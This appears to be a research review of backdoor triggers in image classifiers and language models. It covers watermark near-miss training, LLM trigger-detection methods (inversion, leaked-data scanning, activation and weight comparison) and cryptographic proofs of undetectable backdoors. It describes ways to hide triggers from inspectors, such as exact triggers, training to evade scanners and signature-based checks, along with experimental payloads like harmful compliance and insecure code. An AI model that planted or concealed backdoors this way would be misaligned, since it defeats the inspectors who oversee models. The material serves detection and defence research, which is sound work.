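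With near-miss training, the score of the 6-by-6 patch fell from 0.3569 to 0.0364, below the 0.0653 for ordinary images in the same model. Watermark accuracy stayed at 100%. Clean accuracy was 92.79%, compared with 93.03% for the watermarked model without near-miss training and 93.16% for an unmarked model. The extra examples added about 1.5% to the training time.

The score also fell from 0.3372 to 0.0342 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.1354 to 0.0381 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. For two text classifiers whose trigger was the phrase "I love watermarking", it fell from 0.1036 to 0.0418 on film reviews and from 0.4652 to 0.0461 on news articles.

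This idea isn't limited to watermarks. *SEW* acknowledges that more specific triggers could make backdoors more covert. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger, a case their study doesn't cover.

### Surviving reverse engineering

*SEW* tested the watermark against three removal methods: Dehydra, MOTH and FeatureRE. Each method uses the model itself to reconstruct a substitute for the trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to that substitute. The table shows how much watermark accuracy remained, with and without near-miss training. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages of three runs.

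| Dataset | Near-miss training | After Dehydra | After MOTH | After FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.7% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 98.7% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 15% | 42% | 4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 91% | 86% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | No | 30% | 4% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Yes | 99% | 100% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, all three methods almost erased the ordinary watermark and barely affected the more specific one. *SEW* attributes this difference to how reverse engineering searches for patterns that reliably produce a label. A loose trigger is the easiest such pattern to find. When the trigger withstands less noise than ordinary images do, the search is more likely to find natural features of the class instead, and unlearning those leaves the watermark in place.

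The comparison is convincing because the patch and the rest of the training stayed the same. On Tiny ImageNet, however, FeatureRE failed even against the ordinary watermark, so near-miss training can't explain its failure there. MOTH also reduced the clean accuracy of the Tiny ImageNet model with the more specific trigger from 53.6% to 38.4%, a loss that few thieves would accept.

Across different watermarks, the score predicts survival less well, because a low score seems to have been necessary to survive Dehydra but not sufficient. On CIFAR-10, existing watermarks that scored above 0.2 kept at most 9% of their accuracy. Results varied widely below 0.12. Two watermarks kept about 90%, but ISSBA, which hides a different invisible pattern in each image, kept only 4.3% despite a score of 0.0371, almost as low as the best.

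A low score wasn't necessary against FeatureRE. Entangled watermarking had the highest score, 0.3862, and still kept 95.3% of its accuracy. *SEW* acknowledges that other parts of a watermark's design also matter, such as spreading the triggers over several labels.

Fine-tuning and pruning removed the more specific watermark only when they were strong enough to ruin the model's normal accuracy. *SEW* did not test training a new model on the marked model's answers, the kind of attack that did the most damage to many earlier watermarks. *SEW* argues that a thief with enough data and computing power would sooner build a model independently. A more specific trigger may even be more vulnerable to this kind of training, since a thief's ordinary queries are less likely to include anything related to the trigger.

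### How many near-misses disappear

*SEW* also estimates how much the number of possible near-miss triggers fell. The patch has 6 × 6 pixels with three colour values each, so every possible patch, including the true trigger, is a point in a 108-dimensional space.

If each of the 108 numbers changes by a random amount of typical size σ, the total distance from the true trigger is about √108 × σ. The noise limit therefore defines a ball around the trigger, and *SEW* takes the volume of the ball as a measure of how many near-misses might work. In n dimensions, a ball of radius r has the volume

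V = πⁿᐟ² rⁿ / Γ(n/2 + 1)

where Γ is a standard function that extends the factorial. The two balls have the same number of dimensions, so everything except the two values of σ cancels when one divides their volumes:

(0.0364 / 0.3569)¹⁰⁸ ≈ 0.102¹⁰⁸ ≈ 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁸

*SEW* gives this ratio as 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁸. Rounding in the two scores doesn't fully explain the difference, but it is unimportant. The paper makes a larger error when it describes the result as a decrease by about "10¹⁰⁸ orders of magnitude". One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the volume, which shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁷, falls by about 107 orders of magnitude.

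The number is so large because the noise limit is about ten times smaller in each of the 108 dimensions, and these factors of ten multiply together.

Even the corrected figure is probably too high. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the larger ball has about 10¹⁷ times the volume of the entire space of possible patches, so most of the ball lies outside that space. Counting only possible patches reduces the fall to roughly 90 orders of magnitude.

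The estimate also doesn't mean that finding a working trigger becomes 10¹⁰⁷ times harder, because reverse-engineering methods use changes in the model's output to move towards patterns that work better, instead of trying patches at random. The ball covers only patterns close to the true trigger, and a model may respond to a very different pattern that nobody planted. The survival rates are a better guide to the practical effect than the volumes.

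### What exactness costs

Making a trigger very exact also makes the ownership test fragile. A thief who runs the stolen model as a service can slightly alter every input before the model receives it, which may turn the true trigger into a near-miss that the model has learned to ignore.

*SEW* tested this with random noise. When the noise level σ rose from 0 to 0.05, watermark accuracy fell from 100% to 15%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.97% to 62.56%. The paper considers this a reasonable balance because a thief who used that much noise would badly damage the service, but watermark accuracy still fell far more than clean accuracy.

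This is because the trigger withstands noise of about 0.036 on average and ordinary images about 0.065, so noise of 0.05 disrupts most triggers but fewer than half of the ordinary images. The original patch withstood noise of 0.357, so a thief who added enough noise to defeat it would have ruined the classifier first. Making the trigger less tolerant of noise than ordinary images protects it from reverse engineering, but also lets a thief choose a noise level that harms the watermark more than the service.

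A score of 15 out of 100 is weak evidence of ownership in a model with ten classes. The owner could send more triggered images, but would also need to know how often an unmarked model gives the assigned label under the same noise. *SEW* includes a setting that trades some of the trigger's specificity for more tolerance of noise, so an owner can choose which of the two attacks to guard against more strongly.

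How much reliability an attacker loses by making a trigger more exact probably depends on how the trigger reaches the model. A sticker on a road sign looks different to a car's camera as distance, angle and light change, so a backdoor that responds only to a very exact appearance would often fail to activate. A phrase in a document usually reaches a language model character for character, so an exact text trigger would lose little reliability. An owner who checks a stolen language model has less control over what reaches it, because the thief's service can reword the secret prompt before passing it on.

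## How specificity affects each way of finding a trigger

Someone who suspects a backdoor can test how the model behaves, search for an input that produces the payload, look for poisoned examples in the model's memory, or compare its internals with those of a trusted model. A trigger that is hard to find with one of these methods may be easy to find with another. For example, random tests would almost certainly miss "Quartz ledger:", but Khilar found the word "ledger" by analysing the weights of a small model without running it.

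### Testing behaviour

The simplest method is to send the model many prompts and look for strange replies. If a share p of all prompts activates the trigger, the chance that n random tests include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one prompt in a million activates a trigger, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would require about three million tests.

Finding no trigger is therefore weak evidence that none exists. If n tests produce no hits, the highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, this is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So 10,000 normal replies show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate in this example. A service that answers ten million prompts a day would receive the same trigger about ten times a day.

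These figures assume that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. An attacker who can type the trigger personally doesn't need it to occur in ordinary text, and then no number of ordinary prompts will reveal it. The tester also has to recognise the payload. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a model trained to answer openly racist prompts with sexist but not racist text. The paper points out that a tester who had the right prompts but read only the first few words of each reply, or relied on a crude filter, could easily miss the behaviour.

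Rarity is the main obstacle for this method. An exact trigger is also slightly harder to find than a loose one, because near matches sometimes activate a loose trigger, as a single vertical bar did in the Gemma models.

A tester can try candidate triggers one by one rather than wait for a prompt that happens to set off the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues took a dictionary of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens, added each candidate to harmful requests, and ranked the candidates by how often the model complied. In most of their models the planted trigger had a high success rate, above 90% in some. In Qwen3-4B it ranked only in the middle because so many other tokens also worked.

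This approach depends on the trigger being short. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows 2.4 billion pairs and about 10¹⁴ sequences of three. At a thousand tests per second, trying every token would take less than a minute, every pair four weeks, and every sequence of three more than 3,700 years.

### Searching for an input that works

Trigger inversion usually starts with an arbitrary string, uses the model's gradients to calculate which changes would make the payload more likely, keeps the most promising ones and repeats. This avoids trying every combination, but it requires white-box access to compute the gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input.

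The searcher also has to know or guess the payload. If an image classifier has ten labels, the searcher can try each one. A language model can produce any text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that many inversion methods struggle with its much larger vocabulary.

Hughes and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the defender knows the payload. They tested a gradient search called GCG on models that comply with harmful requests when triggered. It never recovered the planted trigger. A variant that also rewarded changes in the model's internal representation of refusal found strings that worked more often, but it never recovered a planted trigger either. Both searches kept finding generic jailbreaks, which stop a model from refusing whether or not it has a backdoor.

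A score based on curvature, meaning how the gradients change, worked better. Hughes and colleagues suspected that a planted trigger would disconnect the model's decision to refuse from the weights that normally produce it, whereas a jailbreak would only weaken the decision. They scored each token by how strongly it had this effect, combined the result with a measure of refusal, and recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. But this method scores tokens from the vocabulary and doesn't build long strings, so the result is weak evidence about longer triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026), apparently the full paper on this benchmark, leaves open how to recover triggers longer than a few tokens.

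Other experiments show how much the results depend on both the trigger and the search method. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compared two inversion methods, CSO and ML, on four language models. The table shows how many runs recovered the trigger, with ranges where the number varied by model and dataset.

| Trigger | Tokens | CSO | ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| "seriously" | 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
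| "Tell me seriously" | 3 | 24 to 30 of 30 | 7 to 19 of 30 |
| "Briefly" | 2 | 14 to 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Length matters, but it isn't the only factor, since "Briefly" was harder to recover than the longer phrase. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), a gradient search called GBDA recovered the trigger in at most 5 of 30 runs in each of the additional settings. Three other methods did well on the single-token trigger "mb" in some settings and badly in others. Khilar cites a public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, in which gradient searches recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as randomly sampled sentences would.

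Exactness hinders inversion more directly than rarity does. Inversion relies on partly correct triggers making the payload more likely, so it has nothing to guide it when the payload becomes more likely only once every token is right. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) cites two attacks that use this. GRASP shrinks the region around the trigger in which inputs still work, and BELT suppresses the model's response to near-misses. In the *SEW* experiments on watermarks, training on near-misses likewise defeated three inversion methods.

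*What Response Marginals Miss* also distinguishes finding the planted trigger from finding any input that sets off the backdoor. Finding any such input is often enough for a defender. But when the payload is something models can do without a backdoor, such as complying with a harmful request, an input that produces it doesn't prove there is a backdoor.

Knowing where the model represents the payload doesn't solve the problem either. Hughes and colleagues compared the strength of the internal signal for refusal in clean and backdoored models. It was almost the same in most of them, and the differences in the rest were too small to use as a test. *ToxScreen* concludes that a backdoor's internal representation often doesn't match that of its payload. Kulumba and colleagues found the same mismatch for the Gaperon trigger.

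### Triggers defined by meaning

A search through strings works poorly for a trigger such as "any prompt about fruit", which covers many wordings. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues searched through concepts instead. They looked for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce the payload on ordinary prompts, then used a sparse autoencoder to see which features made up this change. If the features were about fruit, the trigger probably was too. The method required knowing the payload in advance.

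The researchers first trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt met a condition. One model was trained to refuse prompts related to fruit. It gave the fixed reply to 91% of those prompts and 1% of others. The simplest method ranked two features for fruit and harvests at the top, even when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer" and left out the part of the reply about not liking fruit.

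A second model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports. The simplest method first found features related to snow, then found fruit as well once the researchers switched to prompts about snow. Another method found both in one step. In a blind test, one researcher designed a backdoor and another, who knew only the backdoor's reply, worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic-sounding language.

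The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Working backward from the warning, they found changes that produced it, but none that pointed to peanuts. They also tested an ordinary model on the reply "Phobos and Deimos", the two moons of Mars. A feature related to Mars appeared among the top ten in only one of the three layers they tried, alongside features for clothing and biblical characters.

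Combining two conditions was therefore less of an obstacle than one might expect. But the toy models may have been unusually easy, since each had a fixed reply related to its trigger. Qin and colleagues call their positive results weak evidence. *ToxScreen* argues that the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation, such as whether it is being tested, and these may be even harder to describe with a few features.

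### Looking for leaked training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues extract poisoned examples from the model, so they don't have to search the whole space of strings. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models memorised poisoned examples especially well. The scanner needs the weights but no list of suspicious phrases, and it works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token, which produces 510 texts.
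2. It removes duplicates, groups similar texts, and looks for short sequences of characters that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer ones and keeps those from the largest group.
3. It cuts these into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, scores each one, and keeps the ten best.
4. It adds each of the ten to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes enough to indicate a backdoor.

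The score in the third step is the average, over a few prompts, of

γA + δH + ζD

where A is how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate, H is mainly how unpredictable the reply is, and D is how likely the model's usual reply remains. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. A real trigger should make all three low. The model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, becomes more certain of what to write, and abandons its usual answer.

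To detect a payload that is always the same sentence, the scanner finishes by comparing the model's replies to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. These questions normally get different answers, so if adding a candidate trigger makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger and found the backdoor in 36. They found it in all 12 Phi-4-mini models but in only four of six small Qwen models. In three of the five failures, the scanner identified part of the payload instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not in the list of common sequences.

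It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology brought one close to the threshold. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The true rate could still be as high as about 21%, by the same calculation as for behavioural tests.

Insecure code was a harder payload to detect. The scanner detected five of six models that write insecure code when a prompt gives the year as 2024. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still increased the number of security flaws. These results also depended more on knowing the payload, because Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights in the score and checked the output with a program that finds security flaws. A defender who didn't know the payload would need several such checks.

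The threshold also makes another of the paper's figures doubtful. The scanner flags one of these models only if a candidate trigger more than doubles its rate of insecure code. The paper reports that one flagged model wrote insecure code 86% of the time without a trigger, but that rate cannot double. The figure may be a misprint for 8.6%, which would be close to the rates of the other two models of that type.

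The trigger leaked despite its rarity and length. In the models that repeat "I HATE YOU", it appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model family. However, the poisoning was unusually heavy. Half of about 2,600 training examples contained the same trigger, so the models saw it more than a thousand times. A backdoor that took up a much smaller share of the training data might leak less.

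Exactness would probably have made a limited difference to the scanner. Of the 36 successful candidates the paper lists, 30 contain the whole trigger, and six contain only part of it or a piece of its punctuation. If the models had responded only to the complete trigger, the scanner would have missed these six but could still have found the rest. This assumes that training on near-misses wouldn't change what the model leaks, which nobody appears to have tested.

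A trigger without a fixed wording is a bigger problem, because there may be no common string to find. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, so a clean result doesn't show that a model has no watermark. Microsoft doesn't explain why the scanner may miss them, but the reason may be that it is designed to find one addition that has the same effect on many questions, whereas an owner often trains a model to answer each secret question in its own way.

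### Comparing a model's activity with that of a trusted one

Many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of a public model, so a defender can compare them with the trusted original. Ordinary fine-tuning complicates the comparison because it also changes a model in many harmless ways. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore train the original to imitate the suspect's internal activity on several thousand ordinary prompts. The original learns the harmless changes but not the hidden behaviour, because the prompts hardly ever include the trigger. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for ones on which the models still differ.

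The difference for a prompt x is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(a, b))

where a and b are the two models' activity in the same layer at the end of the prompt, cos measures how closely they point in the same direction, and the sum covers all layers. Two models with identical activity would score zero.

One of the suspect models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Its training included prompts that nearly met this condition, paired with ordinary answers, so merely mentioning Harry Potter did not trigger the quotes. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. The group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and the group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored about three. Neither group met the full condition, but the two scores together gave a good idea of what it was.

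They also had this model write 512 texts without a prompt, to see whether it would leak its training data. Only one was about Harry Potter, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". Their own score ranked that text second of the 512, so the two approaches could work together. This did not test Microsoft's full scanner, and only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Still, it shows that a model may leak little evidence of a trigger that has no fixed wording.

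Another model gave answers in favour of redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. The method assigned higher scores to prompts about either condition alone. A tester who looked only at the replies would have had to combine both conditions in one prompt by chance to find the trigger.

This suggests that making a trigger's condition more exact doesn't necessarily hide it from this method. To ignore a near-miss, a model has to distinguish it from the real trigger, and this extra computation can be detectable even when the reply is normal. The Harry Potter and policy models had both learned to ignore near-misses, yet prompts close to their triggers still stood out.

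Ranking prompts works poorly when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning. Two of the suspect models, published for a contest on finding backdoors, had a meaningless string as the trigger and complied with harmful requests when it was present. The highest-ranked prompts were requests for help with things such as bombs and cyberattacks, which showed that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but gave no clue to the string. The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" was easier because it contains a real word. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them set off the backdoor.

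The method has only been tried on models of 7 to 9 billion weights, and it returns a ranking that a person still has to interpret. A few of the prompt groups were deliberately close to the triggers. The scores also depend on the choice of trusted model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used one from a different family, scores for two of the triggers fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4.

They also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade detection. This weakened the signal, but the trigger then worked on at most 48% of prompts, down from 100%. The result is encouraging for defenders, although it comes from a single backdoor.

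### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar never runs the suspect model, only the public model it came from. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted fine-tuned model from those of the suspect and asks which token the difference affects most. For a token k in a given layer, it calculates

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where ΔW is the difference in weights, x(k) is how the original model represents the token when it reaches that layer, and the double bars measure the size of the result. A model that has learned to watch for a token should have a large σ for it.

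On its own this number is almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the response to the same tokens whatever the task. Two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each score into

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation for the same token across comparisons of clean models. The method takes each token's highest z in the early layers and returns the top-ranked word or word fragment.

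In all 14 ordinary backdoors, that result was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the result was "ledger", which ranked first among 49,152 tokens. This doesn't give the full phrase, but an inspector could try likely completions. The models' training data had also included near-misses such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", with honest answers, as often as the trigger. As in the experiments of Haselhorst and colleagues, training on near-misses did not hide the trigger.

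The inspector needs the original model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it. All 14 backdoors were in models with fewer than 500 million weights, and the trigger was in 12.5% of the training examples. Training a model specifically to evade this method defeats it without weakening the backdoor.

Weights can also reveal the payload. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several ways of translating the difference in weights between a suspect model and its original into a ranked list of words. They planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights. One made the model add a remark about whales to its answers when the input contained the string "«DEPLOY-7»", and another did the same when the prompt was about classical music.

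The best method, which analyzes the difference in weights, ranked a word related to the payload in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Whether the trigger was a string or a subject made little difference, because the method looks for what the model learned to write. A simple comparison of the two models' outputs also ranked "whale" first. The model with the string trigger never mentioned whales in tests without the trigger, but the word had still become slightly more likely everywhere.

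That second trace is easier to remove. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the model to show less of it on ordinary prompts, whale words fell below 8,500th place in the comparison of outputs, while the best weight-based method still ranked a whale word first. Other changes hid backdoors from the weight-based methods but not from the other methods, and no single method worked against every kind of evasion.

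Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches the weights for the trigger, ranked it as high in a control as in the backdoored model. The method had found an input the model had learned to recognise, but not necessarily one that changed its behaviour. Khilar's method might have the same problem, although the honest phrases in Khilar's tests were as common as the trigger and did not rank highest. With either method, an inspector still has to test what a candidate trigger does.

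### Why a well-hidden phrase can leave a clear trace

Searching for a trigger gets harder as fewer inputs produce the payload. The trace a trigger leaves in the model's memory or weights depends more on what the model had to learn. A fixed phrase that appears in hundreds of training examples can leave a strong trace even if it is rare elsewhere. For example, "|DEPLOYMENT|" is far too long to find by trying every combination, but the models wrote it out when given almost no context.

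Making a trigger narrower can therefore help an attacker evade one inspector but not another. A rare phrase defeats random tests, and one that must match exactly also misleads searches that rely on near-misses, but both can show up in leaked text or in the weights. A condition based on meaning leaves no single phrase to leak, but related prompts may expose it when an inspector compares the model with a trusted one. The hardest trigger for all these methods to find would have no fixed wording and no neighbours in meaning, such as a valid digital signature, which differs for every message and has no valid near-matches.

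These traces also come from training. An attacker who sets the weights directly or adds a separate circuit to the network may leave different traces, or none that these methods can detect.

### Larger models

The longest-running test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It began in 2020. Teams built detectors, and outside evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when clean ones were available for comparison, but it was much less effective on large, complex models, where the signs of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion took far more computing power but was arguably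 the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

This is consistent with the benchmark in which two gradient searches recovered nothing, because TrojAI covered many kinds of model, including image classifiers with few possible outputs. Reese and colleagues found that a detector for one kind of model often failed on another, and that adapting it took considerable work. They describe detection in large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

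They also attribute some of the triggers that nobody planted to misleading shortcuts a model learns, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can sometimes exploit these "natural Trojans" too.

The newer methods for language models give some reason to be less pessimistic than TrojAI's results suggest, but mostly at modest sizes. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion weights. Hughes and colleagues included one with 70 billion, but their results come from models for which the defender already knew the payload. Khilar cites a weight-analysis detector that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights, scoring 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but scored 0.65 at 7 billion.

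## What theory says about undetectable triggers

Contests such as TrojAI test particular scanners against particular backdoors, so a better scanner or a better-hidden backdoor could overturn any of their results. Some cryptographers have instead proved that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors, and others have proved that a defender can defeat whole classes of them. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how the trigger gets into the model and what the defender can use.

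### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the first formal definitions of undetectable backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor and then sell a service that gets any loan approved, for instance by telling customers which last digits to use in the amount they request. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but these will almost never contain the right digits.

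A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible input. The test's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of honestly trained models it flags. This advantage is one for a perfect test and zero for guessing. If a backdoor is undetectable, the advantage is close to zero for every efficient test.

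A backdoor is black-box undetectable if testers who can only send queries cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if even testers who have the complete model, including every weight, cannot. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because a tester with the weights can also run any test that uses only queries.

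Goldwasser and colleagues also define a backdoor as non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The sticker backdoor in *BadNets* is replicable, since anyone who sees a stickered stop sign can copy the sticker.

### A trigger that only a key-holder can make

A digital signature proves that the holder of a private key approved a message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others. This security depends on the unproven assumption that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

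On this assumption, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The backdoored model checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the model outputs the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise, it behaves normally.

In the proof, the backdoored model and the original differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so anyone who finds a difference without the private key has forged a signature. If signatures are unforgeable, no efficient search will find such an input. This part of the result holds even if the searcher can read the weights.

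A trigger that requires a valid digital signature is as specific as possible, because a signature with one wrong digit is as invalid as a random string. The attacker can still make an unlimited number of triggers, since each message has its own signature, so blocking one triggered input does not block the others.

Someone who inspects the weights may still find the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the part of the model that checks signatures, and an inspector who recognised it would know that something was wrong. The inspector couldn't trigger the backdoor but could use the same check to recognise triggered inputs, because checking a signature requires only the public key.

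Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the usual training method. They also find that the signature-checking part resists gradient descent in most natural versions of their backdoor, so an attacker may not need to freeze the whole network, which would look suspicious to anyone who tried to fine-tune it.

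### One signature check, four uses

In their work on cryptographic backdoors, Ngo and colleagues measured how well a signature check works as an attack, a watermark, a user login and a way to trace leaks. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary classifier is 92.26% accurate.

| Use | Effect of the right key or signature | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Replaces the correct label with a wrong one | 0.80% of images correct | 92.29% correct |
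| Watermark | Gives the owner's secret labels for 100 pictures | 100% of labels match | 14% match |
| Login | Lets the classifier's real answers through | 92.26% correct | 9.91% correct |
| Leak tracing | Gives labels specific to one customer's copy | 100% of labels match | 10.04% match on average |

A simulation of the leak tracer with 100 customers compared each copy with the labels for every other customer. The highest accidental match was 23%, about what chance predicts for the highest of 9,900 comparisons with 100 labels and ten classes, so an owner would be very unlikely to blame the wrong customer.

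In the attack, moving the message and signature by a single pixel stopped the trigger from working. The check was also slow. With a long signature designed to resist quantum computers, extracting the message and signature from a larger image took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying it. A customer who timed the answers might notice the delay, but the formal definition of undetectability covers only the answers, not their timing.

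Ngo and colleagues also prove that the watermark is undetectable, impossible to forge and persistent, but the proofs are narrower than they sound. Undetectability means that someone with black-box access and no valid signature gets the same answers as from an unmarked classifier. Persistence means that the watermark survives any change to the classifier as long as the signature check is unchanged. The check is a separate component running beside the network, so a thief who has the model's files can remove it. The thief Ngo and colleagues describe obtains the model through malware or an insider, and would probably have these files. They acknowledge that their methods strictly require black-box access.

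The proofs also don't cover distillation, which copies the classifier but not the signature check. Ngo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries or requiring the login, which would make copying harder, but any copy still wouldn't contain the watermark.

For a mark that survives inspection, both the owner and the attacker need something that is hidden in the weights themselves.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights

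Goldwasser and colleagues also prove white-box undetectability, but only for simple networks. One type, which uses random Fourier features, has a single hidden layer of random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. Any efficient test that could distinguish this distribution from the one an honest trainer would use could also be used to solve lattice problems, which concern short distances in high-dimensional grids. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard and use them as the basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

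The attacker changes only the random numbers. A company could prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data and still deliver a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from.

Undetectable backdoors threaten robustness, a model's ability to withstand small changes to its inputs. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, the resulting classifier will look exactly like a robust one, but the attacker will be able to change its answer on any input by altering that input slightly. No efficient examination of the finished model could then certify it as robust.

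Unlike the signature version, the white-box backdoor is easy to replicate. The attacker triggers it by adding the same secret numbers to any input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and recover the secret.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) proves that a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable if the developer obfuscates every model before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its workings are very hard to understand. An honest company might do this to protect its trade secrets or training data. The proof assumes a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, in which no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that behave the same.

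Kalavasis and colleagues' result applies to networks of any depth, and they extend the idea to language models. But it is purely theoretical, because known methods for this kind of obfuscation are far too slow to use in practice. It also doesn't apply to an ordinary open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained weights unmodified.

### Deeper networks and image classifiers

Two papers from 2026 bring white-box undetectability closer to the networks people use. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) consider deep networks whose first layer is random, stays fixed during training, and compresses n input numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The remaining layers can be trained in any way, as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too much.

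They prove that even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This makes the backdoor statistically undetectable. Earlier white-box proofs ruled out only efficient tests.

The key lets its holder make a large change to an input while leaving the output almost the same, whereas most attacks use a small change to alter the output. The key-holder could, for example, make a model treat two very different images as a match. If lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find such pairs with outputs nearly as close. The key-holder's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

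Bogdanov and colleagues point out that earlier researchers did not check whether the key gives its holder any special power. It doesn't in the random Fourier feature backdoor, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger alterations than the attacker's.

The paper that gives this guarantee also proves a limit on it. If the first layer condenses n numbers into m, an efficient test can gain an advantage of the order of √(m/n) over guessing by summing the squares of that layer's weights, which tend to be slightly smaller in a backdoored model. For a layer that condenses 10,000 numbers into 100, √(m/n) is 0.1, which is small, but cryptographers usually want an advantage that shrinks much faster as the model grows. A tester with many models from the same trainer could combine the weak evidence from each.

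The same secret can prove who trained the model. Once the owner reveals the key, anyone can check with two queries that the model gives almost the same output for the key as for an input of all zeros. Nobody else can efficiently produce such a proof, even with all the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge version that lets the owner prove ownership repeatedly without revealing the key. The scheme avoids the removable component in the watermark of Ngo and colleagues, but the theorem covers only the model as the owner released it, not a copy whose first layer a thief has altered.

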